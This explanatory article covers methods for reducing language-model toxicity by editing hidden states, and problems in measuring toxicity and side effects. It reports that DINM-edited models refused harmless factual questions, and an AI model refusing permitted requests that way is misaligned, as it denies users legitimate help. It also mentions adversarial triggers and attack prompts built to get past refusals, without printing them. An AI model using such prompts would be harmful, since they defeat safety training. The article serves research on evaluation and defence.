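# Reducing toxic output by editing the hidden states of language models, and whether the gains hold across model families and sizes

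## What a hidden-state edit is

In language model research, detoxification usually means reducing the rude, insulting or hateful text a model produces. Most methods involve more training. A hidden-state edit instead changes the intermediate numbers a model computes between its input and its next word.

A language model is a neural network that takes text as input and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). To generate text, a program picks a token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Developers make a base model by pretraining, which means adjusting the network's weights (its stored numbers) until it accurately predicts the tokens in a very large corpus, much of it web text. An instruction-tuned model is trained further on requests paired with good answers, and often on human judgements of which answer is better.

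A base model learns to continue text the way its training corpus does, including abusive text. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) ran an automatic toxicity classifier over the training corpus of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and rated 4.3% of its roughly 8 million documents as toxic. The figure for an open-source replica of the corpus was 2.1%. They then cut about 100,000 web sentences in half and had five models continue the first halves. GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries for 88% of the toxic openings and 48% of the harmless ones, though any single continuation is toxic less often. Some of the harmless openings that led every model to produce toxic text ended in an opening quotation mark or a fragment such as "full of".

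The training corpus is probably not the whole explanation. Users can set the model CTRL to write in the style of Wikipedia, and in that setting it produced much less toxicity than the other models when it started without a prompt. When it was given harmless openings from the web, however, its toxicity reached 44%, close to GPT-2's, because the model continues in the style of the opening.

### The parts of a transformer

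Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with the same design. The model first looks up a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, for each token. Every layer then adds something to that vector. The running total is the residual stream, and the vector that the model has computed for a token at a given layer is a hidden state, or activation. Leaving out a rescaling step called layer normalisation, and following the description in Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Detoxifying Language Models via Toxification Reversal*, one layer does this:

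x_new = x + a + MLP(x + a)

Here x is the token's vector as it enters the layer, and a is the output of the attention heads, which carry information between tokens. Each head computes a key and a value for every token. It compares the current token with the keys of the tokens so far and adds up their values, weighted by how well each key matches the current token. The keys and values of past tokens stay the same as the text grows, so programs store them instead of recomputing them.

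The MLP layer works on one token at a time. It first computes a list of neuron activations m₁, …, mₙ from its input, and then multiplies that list by an output matrix W. If v₁, …, vₙ are the columns of W, the result is a weighted sum:

MLP output = Wm = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ

The v's are called value vectors and are unrelated to the values in attention. They stay fixed after training, while the m's change from token to token. Writing the layer this way lets us examine a single value vector and see which words it makes more likely. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) found that single value vectors often promote a concept that a person can recognise. They used this finding to control GPT-2's predictions and reduce its toxicity by almost 50%.

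After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

### Four places to intervene

Methods for reducing toxic output change the training data, the weights, the token probabilities or the hidden states. Data methods filter out toxic documents before pretraining, or continue pretraining on clean ones. A crude way to change token probabilities is to set the probability of every word on a blocklist to zero.

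Developers usually change a model's weights by training it further. In direct preference optimization (DPO), for example, they train it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Researchers are interested in a model's internals partly because such training can leave the sources of toxic output in place. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that DPO made GPT-2 less toxic while barely changing its parameters, each of which kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original (1 would mean the same direction). The value vectors that promote toxic words remained and could still elicit toxic text, but many tiny changes had together made the model avoid them.

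Gehman and colleagues compared remedies of several kinds on GPT-2. The figures below give the share of openings with at least one toxic continuation.

| Remedy | What it changes | Toxic openings | Harmless openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 88% | 48% |
| Further pretraining on non-toxic text | Training data | 59% | 23% |
| Further pretraining with toxicity labels | Training data | 84% | 44% |
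| Raising the odds of non-toxic tokens | Token probabilities | 80% | 39% |
| Blocklist of words | Token probabilities | 81% | 43% |
| PPLM | Hidden states | 49% | 17% |

Banning bad words achieves little, and no method in the table solves the problem. PPLM (Plug and Play Language Model) has the best results, though the comparison may be biased in its favor. Because the method was so slow, Gehman and colleagues ran it on 10,000 openings rather than the full set. They also generated only 10 continuations per opening, against 25 for the other methods, which gave PPLM fewer chances to produce a toxic one.

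Some papers sort the methods differently. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) adds a category for guardrails, which are separate programs that screen prompts and answers. It also groups PPLM with decoding methods, which act on token probabilities, as does *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Autoregressive Reward Guided Representation Editing* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025). This grouping has some basis, since PPLM runs again at each token to shift the next-token distribution, but it does so by changing values inside the model.

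### PPLM, an early example

In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) left GPT-2's weights unchanged and attached a small classifier to its internal representations. For detoxification, they trained a single-layer classifier on online comments labeled for toxicity. The procedure runs at each token.

1. The model processes the text so far, and the classifier estimates how toxic the continuation is likely to be.
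2. A backward pass computes the gradient g, the direction in which the stored keys and values would have to move to make the text less toxic.
3. The program adds a small step in that direction to a running correction ΔH, by the rule ΔH ← ΔH + α·g/‖g‖^γ. The number α sets the size of the step and γ how strongly to normalise it. The program repeats this 3 to 10 times.
4. The model runs once more with the altered keys and values, and the program samples the next token.

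Used alone, this procedure soon produces unnatural text that scores well on the classifier without having the intended attribute. Dathathri and colleagues therefore added a penalty for departing from the unedited model's predictions, and sampled from a blend of the edited and unedited distributions.

The share of toxic outputs fell from 63.6% to 4.6% on adversarial triggers, which are strings that an attacker has optimised to make GPT-2 produce racist text. The results were weaker on three ordinary prompts that each named a group of people, where the toxic share went from 10% to 6%, from 12% to 4%, and from 8% to 10%. These percentages are small and one of them rose, so the evidence for everyday use was weak in 2019. The later test by Gehman and colleagues, on thousands of openings from web text, is better evidence.

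PPLM is slow because every token needs several forward and backward passes through the network. Gehman and colleagues measured 14 seconds per generation with PPLM and 0.2 seconds with plain GPT-2, a factor of 70. Later methods are designed in large part to avoid most of this computation.

### Temporary and permanent edits

PPLM is a temporary edit that acts while the model generates, so setting its strength to zero restores the original model. The method of Leong and colleagues is also temporary, but it needs no classifier or gradients. For each token, it runs the prompt twice in one batch, once after a prefix that invites harmful text and once after a prefix that invites the opposite. The difference between the two runs at each attention head serves as a toxic direction. The method then runs the prompt without a prefix and subtracts a scaled copy of that difference from each head's output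 for the last token.

A method can also compute an edit once from hidden states and then write it into the weights. ProFS, the method in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO* (2024), finds a toxic subspace in the activations and removes it from the MLP weights. For this kind of edit, changing the weights is the same operation as changing the hidden states, so it belongs with hidden-state edits.

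To see this, let u₁, …, u_k be toxic directions of length 1 at right angles to one another, and let P = u₁u₁ᵀ + … + u_ku_kᵀ. For any vector z, Pz is the part of z that lies in the toxic subspace, and (I − P)z is what remains once that part is gone. Suppose one wants to strip the toxic part from the output of an MLP layer at every token. The output is Wm, so the edited output is (I − P)(Wm). Matrix multiplication is associative, which gives

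(I − P)(Wm) = ((I − P)W)m

The right-hand side is the output of an unmodified program running with a new matrix, (I − P)W. Since m appears on both sides untouched, the equality holds for every token of every prompt. In terms of value vectors, the edit replaces each vᵢ by (I − P)vᵢ, so that no neuron in the layer can push along a toxic direction any more, however active it is. (Papers that write vectors as rows put the projection on the right, as W(I − P). If the layer also adds a constant bias vector, that needs the same projection.)

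The equality covers only what one MLP layer adds to the residual stream, so attention heads and other layers can still write along the same directions. It also requires P to be fixed in advance. PPLM and the method of Leong and colleagues compute a new correction for each token, which no single replacement matrix could reproduce. The permanent edit can't adapt in this way, but it adds nothing to the running time.

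Both kinds of edit require access to the model's internals, to read the activations and then either alter them during computation or save new weights. PPLM also needs gradients. An interface that only accepts and returns text doesn't allow this. Gehman and colleagues measured the toxicity of GPT-3 through OpenAI's interface, but ran all their detoxification experiments on GPT-2, whose weights were public. In practice, hidden-state edits are available to a model's developer and to anyone working with downloadable weights.

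### Two meanings of "detoxify"

So far, "detoxified" has described a model whose continuations contain less abuse. Other researchers use the word instead for a model that declines harmful requests. A question about where to sell stolen art contains no rude words, and neither would a helpful answer, so an insult classifier would likely pass both. Dan and colleagues treat "safety failure" and "toxicity elicitation" as two views of one problem, which makes sense in a survey of attacks but is less helpful for interpreting test results. A model could politely explain counterfeiting and still do well on a test for abusive language, and a model that refused every request would get a perfect score on a test of whether it declines harmful ones.

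*Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the second meaning. Its benchmark, SafeEdit, combines 540 harmful questions in nine categories with 48 attack prompts, texts that people wrap around a question to get past a model's refusals. A classifier judges whether each response is safe.

DINM (Detoxifying with Intraoperative Neural Monitoring) starts from one harmful query with a safe and an unsafe answer. It compares the hidden states for the two answers and selects the layer where they differ most. It then tunes only the MLP output matrix of that layer for a few steps, raising the probability of the safe answer while limiting changes to the model's response to a harmless request. DINM uses hidden states only to choose the layer, then edits the weights permanently through ordinary gradient training.

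On LLaMA2-7B-Chat, an instruction-tuned model from Meta, DINM raised the average defence success rate from 43.51% to 86.74% across four tests of generalisation. In these tests, the question, the attack prompt or both differ from the example used for the edit, or the attack prompt is missing. On the query used for the edit, defence success rose from 44.44% to 96.02%. Part of the gain comes from a sentence that DINM appends to every query, telling the model to answer if the request is reasonable. Arithmetic on Wang and colleagues' ablation results puts the four-test average at about 65% with the sentence alone and about 78% with the edit alone.

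Before editing, LLaMA2-7B-Chat already gave safe responses to 84% of harmful questions that came without an attack prompt, so most of what DINM added was resistance to attacks. Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model with no safety training, gave safe responses to 50% of the same questions. DINM raised its average across four tests from 47.30% to 96.84%.

The edit also reduced Mistral's general performance more than LLaMA2's. Mistral's score on trivia questions fell from 51.2 to 47.5, while LLaMA2's fell from 55.2 to 53.4, and Mistral's summaries got worse. Wang and colleagues saw repetitive text after the edit, as well as refusals to answer harmless questions. When asked which city is the seat of the International Criminal Court, the edited models usually produced an apology and a statement that they had no opinions.

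## How toxicity and its side effects are measured in text

To test whether an edit has made a model less toxic, researchers usually have the model continue prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of web sentences cut in half, and score the continuations with a classifier. Gehman and colleagues chose the sentences using Perspective API, a free toxicity classifier from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, and took 25,000 from each quarter of the score range. A prompt counts as toxic if Perspective scores it above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Researchers who need a quicker test often use only the challenge subset, 1,199 prompts that are especially likely to draw out toxic text.

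### From one prompt to a benchmark score

Given a harmless prompt such as "The new coach walked into the room and", the model writes 25 continuations, which differ because the sampling is random. A toxicity classifier scores each continuation without its prompt, so the words the researchers supplied don't affect the score. The researchers repeat this for the other prompts and normally report results for toxic and harmless prompts separately.

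That leaves 25 scores per prompt to summarise. Write s_ij for the score of continuation j of prompt i. The simplest summary is average toxicity, the mean of all the s_ij. Two other measures go back to Gehman and colleagues, as Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) explain in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*:

expected maximum toxicity = mean over prompts i of (max over j of s_ij)

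toxicity probability = share of prompts i for which (max over j of s_ij) > 0.5

These measures can disagree. In the invented example below, two models each write three continuations for two prompts.

| | Scores, prompt 1 | Scores, prompt 2 | Average toxicity | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 50% |
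| Model B | 0.4, 0.4, 0.55 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 100% |

Model A is nearly always harmless but once writes something very toxic, while Model B is mildly unpleasant throughout. Model A has a lower average toxicity and toxicity probability, but Model B has a lower expected maximum toxicity. A developer who mainly wants to avoid even one very toxic output might reasonably choose Model B.

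Toxicity probability also depends on how many continuations the researchers sample, even when the model stays the same. If each continuation independently has a 2% chance of being toxic, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in k tries is 1 − 0.98^k, which is about 40% for 25 tries, 18% for 10 and 10% for 5.

Papers often report an improvement as a relative reduction, which is the fall in the score divided by the score before the edit. A fall from 0.4 to 0.3 is a relative reduction of 25%.

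### The classifiers behind the scores

Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to drive people out of a discussion. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study Jigsaw's Perspective API, 61 of which used it to evaluate language models. They point out that the people who labelled the API's training data used a looser standard than the public definition, under which a comment was toxic if it was either rude or likely to make someone leave.

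A Perspective score reflects the classifier's confidence that a text is toxic, which Jigsaw normalised on a dataset where half the texts were toxic. A score of 0.8 doesn't mean that 80% of readers would object, or that the text is twice as toxic as one that scores 0.4. Average scores are useful for comparing two versions of a model on the same test, but they have no obvious meaning on their own. The service also scored only the first 501 characters of each input, an undocumented limit, so it would miss anything toxic later in a long answer.

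Detoxify is the most popular open alternative. Its developers built it on BERT, an early transformer for analysing text, and trained it on comments from three Jigsaw competitions, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. They warn that it scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent. Its advantage is that anyone can download it and keep using the same version. *CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses it to test an edit to selected attention heads.

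Many papers, including *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2026), instead use classifiers based on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. The term "RoBERTa classifier" describes only an architecture, so the classifiers in two papers may have different training data.

Language models can also be used to classify outputs. LlamaGuard and PolyGuard, which were tuned for this task, use both the prompt and the answer to classify whether the answer is unsafe, which covers violence, self-harm and privacy violations as well as hateful language. Beniwal and Singh (2026), in *Where Does Toxicity Live?*, ran both on the same outputs from five small models. Before any edit, LlamaGuard flagged 0.4% of Gemma-2-2B's outputs, and PolyGuard flagged 28.2%. For a small Qwen model, the figures were 2.6% and 44.8%.

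Editing attention layers also improved results according to LlamaGuard but made them worse according to PolyGuard. Beniwal and Singh, who made the edit, think this is because PolyGuard penalises refusals and evasive answers, which LlamaGuard ignores. That's plausible, but they collected no human ratings to show which judge was more accurate.

### Why scores from different papers rarely compare

Perspective has changed over the years, mostly without notice. In February 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored RealToxicityPrompts, whose published scores date from 2020, and found that the classifier had become more lenient. The number of toxic prompts had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. (They report a 49% drop, but these counts give 46%.) Of the 25,000 full sentences that had originally scored above 0.75, only about 5,000 still did.

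This matters whenever a paper copies another method's score from an earlier publication. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the published outputs of UDDIA, a detoxification method that had appeared months earlier, and its expected maximum toxicity dropped from 33.2% to 23.6%. A paper could therefore have reported a 29% relative reduction over UDDIA for a new method that was no better. The shift wasn't uniform across methods, so no single correction factor would fix old results. After rescoring, UDDIA looked more toxic relative to other methods than it had at publication, while further pretraining on non-toxic text looked less toxic.

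Rescoring changed results even on HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a well-maintained leaderboard that tests many models on common tasks. HELM had been running for about six months and covered 37 models when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored its stored outputs. The share of toxic continuations changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. One OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd.

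As of October 2026, Perspective is still in service, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as its last day. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access in February. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. The archive will help people study the classifier, but it can't be used to score the output of a new model. After the shutdown, nobody will be able to rerun an old method and a new one and score both with the same version of Perspective.

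A fixed classifier would only partly solve the problem of comparing results across papers, because papers also differ in how they prompt models and sample text. HELM samples 5 continuations for each of 1,000 prompts, where the original protocol samples 25. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues take their test prompts from TET, a set of 2,546 prompts. According to Dan and colleagues, TET's creators filtered these from a million real conversations with language models. Papers also differ in the length of the continuations and in how randomly they sample tokens. If one paper reports 10% toxicity and another 20%, the difference could come from any of these choices. Comparisons are much more reliable when a single team runs every method under the same conditions.

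### Measuring what an edit damages

An edit can also make a model worse at writing. The usual check is perplexity. For a text with tokens x₁, …, xₙ,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁))

where the sum runs over all n tokens and p is the probability that a model assigns to each token given the ones before it. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

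Papers use "perplexity" for two different tests. In one, used in the CausalDetox experiments, an unedited model scores text written by the edited model. Garbled output gets a high perplexity, but repetitive output can get a very low one because repetition is easy to predict. In the other test, the edited model predicts ordinary human writing, usually from Wikipedia. A rise in perplexity here shows that the edit has damaged the model's general language ability, but the test doesn't measure what the model writes after a toxic prompt.

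The Wikipedia test is especially easy to pass for edits that act only when they detect toxicity. In the method of Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, a small classifier estimates how toxic each token's hidden state is and scales the edit accordingly. By design, the edit should have almost no effect on an encyclopedia article, so a good Wikipedia score is expected and is little evidence that the model still makes sense in conversations where the edit is active.

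Other tests measure whether the model has kept its knowledge. Zero-shot accuracy is the share of questions, usually multiple-choice, that a model answers correctly without seeing any worked examples. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) has four-option questions on school, university and professional subjects, so guessing gives about 25%. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues put five worked examples before each question, and the unedited Qwen 2.5 7B answered 74.2% correctly. A model could pass such a test and still write poor paragraphs, because it only has to choose an option.

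Most edits have a strength setting, and turning it up tends to reduce toxicity but worsen side effects. A method can therefore look better merely because its developers tested it at a higher strength. To prevent this, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues let each method raise Wikipedia perplexity by at most 5% and lower MMLU by at most 3%, then compare the lowest toxicity each reaches within those limits. They also plot results across a range of strengths, which is more informative because the limits are arbitrary.

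### When toxicity falls to zero

The need for these checks is clearest in an experiment by Beniwal and Singh, who varied the strength of TRNE, their permanent weight edit, and the number of layers it changes. These are two of their results for Llama-3.2-3B, with perplexity measured on Wikipedia text.

| Setting | Unsafe outputs (LlamaGuard) | Unsafe outputs (PolyGuard) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
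| 5 layers, strength 5 | 2.2% → 1.0% | 37.8% → 32.2% | 22.2 → 24.8 |
| 10 layers, strength 20 | 2.2% → 0% | 39.8% → 0% | 22.2 → 9,297 |

The stronger edit scored perfectly on toxicity, and two independent judges found nothing unsafe in the output, but the model no longer produced coherent text. Its perplexity rose by 9,275, which means that the probability it gives to the correct next token fell by a factor of about 420 on average. Beniwal and Singh call this their worst case.

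Safety judges can rate incoherent text as unsafe. With the same settings, the perplexity of Gemma-2-2B rose from 29.9 to 1,745, and the share of its outputs that PolyGuard rated unsafe rose by 21 percentage points. It seems that judges can label gibberish as either safe or unsafe, so neither a high nor a low toxicity score from a collapsed model is useful.

One response is to combine toxicity and perplexity in a single number. Shaik, Mazhar and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Experts*, propose the TPH (Toxicity-Perplexity Harmonic) score, the harmonic mean of toxicity reduction and perplexity preservation:

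TPH(T, P) = 2 · T · (1/(1 + |P|)) / (T + 1/(1 + |P|))

The TPH score is the harmonic mean of T and 1/(1 + |P|), where T is the relative reduction in toxicity and P is the relative change in perplexity, both as fractions. If perplexity rises, 1/(1 + |P|) is the old perplexity divided by the new one. EigenShift, a method from the same paper as the score, edits a model's final layer. On LLaMA-2, it lowered toxicity from 11.13% to 4.71%, so T = 0.577, and raised perplexity from 6.23 to 9.84, so 1/(1 + |P|) = 0.633. Its TPH score is therefore 2 × 0.577 × 0.633 / (0.577 + 0.633), or about 60%.

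The score is a harmonic mean, so it stays low if either part is low. For the TRNE collapse, where T = 1 and the perplexity ratio is 22.17/9,297, the score is about 0.5%. But the score also has every weakness of the toxicity figure used to calculate it. The milder TRNE setting scores 25% with PolyGuard's figures and 68% with LlamaGuard's, for the same edit and outputs.

Readers may also disagree with the equal weighting. A method that removed all toxicity and doubled perplexity would score 67%, ahead of EigenShift on LLaMA-2. Because the formula uses the absolute value of P, it also penalises an edit that lowers perplexity. One of the published scores is inconsistent with the figures beside it. On the model MPT-7B, the neuron-damping method AurA reduced toxicity from 11.13% to 2.83%. That is a 75% reduction, but Shaik and colleagues print 99.75% and a TPH score of 93.9%. If the two toxicity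 figures are right, AurA's TPH score should be 81%, which is below EigenShift's 87.7%.

A failure less severe than TRNE's can go undetected. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, rate the fluency of their CausalDetox outputs on a three-point scale. In one setting for LLaMA-3-8B, toxicity dropped from 0.475 to 0.011 while the perplexity of the generated text rose from 13.0 to 29.9. The TPH score is about 60%, the same as EigenShift's on LLaMA-2, though the two papers compute perplexity differently. But while perplexity little more than doubled, the fluency rating fell by about 70%, from 1.47 to 0.45. Reading a sample of the outputs would have quickly revealed the problem.

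### Whether a lower score means less harm

An edited model may stay fluent and score lower on toxicity but still produce hostile text that the classifier misses. Perspective often misses implicit hate, which disparages a group without slurs and relies on the reader's background knowledge. It can also flag people who are arguing against hate speech. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test on tweets by members of the US Congress that human coders had marked for political incivility. Perspective's F1 score never exceeded 0.33 at any threshold the researchers chose. (F1 combines the share of flagged tweets that are really uncivil with the share of uncivil tweets that get flagged, and 1 is perfect.) Incivility differs somewhat from toxicity, but many papers use Perspective's score as if it covered both.

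Wang and colleagues included prompts of this kind in their tests of a hidden-state edit. They built them from ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups, and Implicit Hate, a human-selected collection of veiled hate speech. On LLaMA-3-8B, the edit lowered average toxicity from 0.250 to 0.183 for the ToxiGen prompts and from 0.299 to 0.214 for the Implicit Hate prompts. However, the scores came from Detoxify, which shares Jigsaw's definition of toxicity and may well share Perspective's blind spots, so an edit that replaced open insults with insinuation might score equally well.

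Wang and colleagues also asked two people to rate 60 generations without knowing which method had produced them. The rate of toxic outputs was 0.240 for the unedited model and 0.184 for the edited one, a relative reduction of 23%. Fluency fell from 1.89 to 1.79 out of 2. Detoxify also showed a reduction in toxicity, but the human test is too small to establish how much the edit helped. Even if each method had 60 outputs of its own, the difference amounts to three or four texts. The raters agreed on 87% of their toxicity judgements, but two raters who each called a fifth of the texts toxic at random would still agree on about 68%.

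Classifiers can also find toxicity where there is none. In Jigsaw's early tests, Perspective scored the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic. Studies from 2019 to 2021 found that classifiers too often flagged African-American English and slurs that the targeted groups had reclaimed. The concern at the time was mainly about filtering. Using such a classifier to remove "toxic" documents cuts a disproportionate amount of minority speech and makes the resulting model worse at understanding it. These older findings don't show what editing hidden states does.

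An edit could cause a similar loss through its calibration data, which need toxic and non-toxic labels that often come from a classifier. Beniwal and Singh, for example, sort RealToxicityPrompts into toxic and neutral prompts by the scores that come with the dataset. If dialect is overrepresented among the texts labelled toxic, the computed "toxic direction" could partly represent dialect, and the edit would suppress dialect along with toxicity. A classifier with the same bias would then score the loss of dialect as a reduction in toxicity.

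Perplexity on Wikipedia text would hardly reflect this damage. A better test would measure perplexity on dialect text, and on harmless sentences that name minority groups, before and after the edit. Many of the prompts in the main CausalDetox results concern such groups, but the results only show whether hostile text decreases, not whether the model can still write ordinary text about the same people. In 2026, Dan and colleagues still listed the suppression of dialect and identity-related language as an open problem in detoxification.

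Outside English, the first difficulty is finding suitable prompts. Dan and colleagues describe two large sets. PolygloToxicityPrompts has 425,000 prompts in 17 languages, taken from text that people had written. Models tend to produce more toxic text in languages with fewer resources. RTP-LX covers 28 languages. People adapted its prompts to each language and culture instead of merely translating them, and native speakers labelled harms including insults and microaggressions.

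The scores themselves are a greater obstacle. One study that Hartmann and colleagues cite found that Perspective gave an English insult 0.97 and the equivalent Hindi word 0.10. Another found that German text scored higher than comparable text in other languages. Comparing raw scores between languages is therefore meaningless. Even a before-and-after test within Hindi could fail, because a model that often used the insult could score low before the edit.

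## Shifting hidden states along a toxic direction

The simplest hidden-state edit subtracts the same vector from a hidden state each time the model computes it. This relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a language model represents a concept as a direction in its hidden-state space. If two texts differ only in that concept, the difference between their hidden states should point roughly the same way whatever the texts are about. *DESTEIN* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "king" and "queen", whose hidden states should differ along a general male-female direction.

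Shifting hidden states along a toxic direction assumes that toxicity corresponds to a direction in those states, and this seems to hold better in some parts of a model than in others. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the output of every attention head in GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) to tell toxic text from non-toxic text. The classifier was highly accurate at one head in layer 23 but little better than guessing at another in layer 12. Subtracting a toxic direction from the head in layer 12 would mostly add noise.

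To be useful for editing, a direction that separates toxic from non-toxic text must also influence the next word and be fairly free of other content. A classifier might detect toxicity in a head that has no influence on the next word, and editing that head would not reduce toxic output. Subtracting the direction also removes any other content it contains.

### The difference of means

Suppose a text's hidden state is c + u if the text is toxic and c if it isn't, where u is the toxic direction and c stands for everything else about the text. Take n contrast pairs, and write hᵢ⁺ for the hidden state of the toxic text in pair i and hᵢ⁻ for that of the non-toxic text. The two texts never match perfectly in their other content, so

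hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻ = u + eᵢ

where eᵢ is whatever else differs between them. Averaging over the pairs gives

d = (1/n) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻) = u + (1/n) Σ eᵢ

Accidental differences cancel out as n grows. A difference that recurs in most pairs stays in d however many pairs one collects.

The average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, so d is the mean toxic state minus the mean non-toxic state, regardless of which toxic text is paired with which non-toxic one. Pairing helps only because it makes the two groups alike in topic and wording. When Li and colleagues replaced matched pairs with unmatched ones from the same pool, expected maximum toxicity rose only from 0.203 to 0.216.

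The edit is h′ = h − a·d, where h is the hidden state, d is the average toxic state minus the average non-toxic state, and a is the strength. Some papers define d with the opposite sign and add it, which gives the same edit. At a = 1, the edit moves the average toxic state exactly onto the average non-toxic state.

In this invented example, hidden states have two coordinates, the first tracking toxicity and the second informality. The toxic texts have hidden states (4, 1) and (5, 3), and their non-toxic partners have (1, 1) and (2, 1). The differences are (3, 0) and (3, 2), which average to d = (3, 1). The second coordinate of d is not zero because the toxic text in the second pair was also more informal than its partner. The table shows the edit applied to a new toxic state and a new harmless one.

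| Strength a | Toxic state | Harmless state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (5, 2) | (1, 1) |
| 0.5 | (3.5, 1.5) | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| 1 | (2, 1) | (−2, 0) |
| 3 | (−4, −1) | (−8, −2) |

At a = 1, the toxic state matches one of the non-toxic examples, as intended, but the harmless state moves to −2 on the toxicity coordinate, where there are no toxic or non-toxic examples. At a = 3, both states are far from anything the later layers processed in training, so there is no reason to expect sensible text. Every setting also has the unintended effect of making the output more formal.

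Real models show the same trade-off. Li and colleagues varied the strength of their edit on GPT-2 Large and measured the perplexity of the continuations.

| Strength | Expected maximum toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.426 | 27.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.270 | 32.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.203 | 39.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.107 | 66.4 |

The decline in fluency can be much more abrupt. When Wang and colleagues edited 18 attention heads of Mistral-7B for CausalDetox, raising the edit strength from 2 to 5 cut average toxicity from 0.289 to 0.046. But it also raised perplexity from 9.5 to 71.8 and lowered the fluency rating from 1.79 to 0.30 out of 2.

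### Where contrast pairs come from, and what else they contain

A widely reused set of pairs, associated with *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, matches sentences from Wikitext-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, with toxic versions generated by PPLM. Such pairs are easy to produce in bulk, but the two texts in each pair may differ in more than toxicity. PPLM tends to make text less natural, and insults are rare in encyclopaedic prose, so a direction computed from these pairs could partly represent clumsiness or the contrast between formal and casual writing.

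Li and colleagues tried to avoid this by starting from toxic text that the model had written. GPT-2 Large generated 10,000 texts without a prompt, and the researchers kept the 500 that Perspective scored as most toxic. GPT-4 then rewrote each one to keep its meaning in a "non-toxic, respectful, and positive manner". The researchers dropped pairs in which the model assigned one text a much higher probability than the other, since such pairs might reflect a difference in fluency rather than toxicity. Finally, they put a short cue before each text, labelling it as toxic or non-toxic.

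These pairs also have confounds, because GPT-4 wrote only the non-toxic side and was instructed to make it positive as well as polite. An angry but inoffensive complaint might therefore be closer to the toxic side than to the non-toxic side.

Still, the source of the pairs mattered. With pairs from ParaDetox, a dataset of toxic sentences and polite rewrites by people, expected maximum toxicity was 0.327 at a perplexity of 32.1. With pairs from the model's own text, it was 0.270 at the same perplexity (see the table above).

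For CausalDetox, Wang and colleagues used a single model, Vicuna-13B, to write both a polite and a toxic paraphrase of each sentence. They chose Vicuna because the Llama models they tried often refused to write the toxic version. Vicuna also failed for about 12% of the sentences from ToxiGen, which Wang and colleagues attribute to more explicit and aggressive source text, so the paraphrase pairs are probably missing some of the worst material.

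They also ran a control to show that pairing the texts matters. When they shuffled the non-toxic texts, the edit had almost no effect: toxicity was 0.248, against 0.250 for the unedited model. But the formula they give for this control is a plain average, which shuffling can't change. The experiment must have differed from its description, so it is poor evidence about pairing.

Plain averaging also gives every example the same weight, though some express the concept weakly or mix it with others. Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (*Steering by Influence*, 2026) instead base the weights on influence scores, which estimate how a model's behaviour would change if one example had counted slightly more in training. They write prompts with two endings, only one of which expresses the concept, and look for examples that would make that ending relatively more likely while disturbing other predictions as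 little as possible. They then convert the scores into weights, using a temperature setting to control how evenly the weight is spread, from equal across all examples to all on one.

The scores are computed separately for each layer, so an example can count heavily in one layer and hardly at all in another. Dixon and colleagues use the weights to fit maps between two sets of activations, and report better toxicity suppression than earlier methods that fit such maps. The same weights could be used in a difference of means, where they would help with weak examples but would not remove a confound shared by the most influential examples.

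### Toxification reversal and DeStein

Toxification reversal, the 2023 method of Leong and colleagues, needs no contrast pairs because it computes a new direction for every token from the two prefixed runs described earlier. If an attention head outputs v⁻ for the last token after the negative prefix and v⁺ after the positive one, the direction for that head is Δ = v⁻ − v⁺. The method then edits the run without a prefix in two steps.

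1. The program replaces each head's output v for the last token with v − p^0.4 · q^0.6 · Δ. Here p = 1 + ‖Δ‖, which is larger where the prefixes make more difference. The factor q is 1 plus the cosine similarity between v and the head's output at the end of the negative prefix, or just 1 if that similarity is negative.
2. The program rescales the edited outputs so that their combined length in each layer is the same as before, which keeps the states from drifting too far from normal values.

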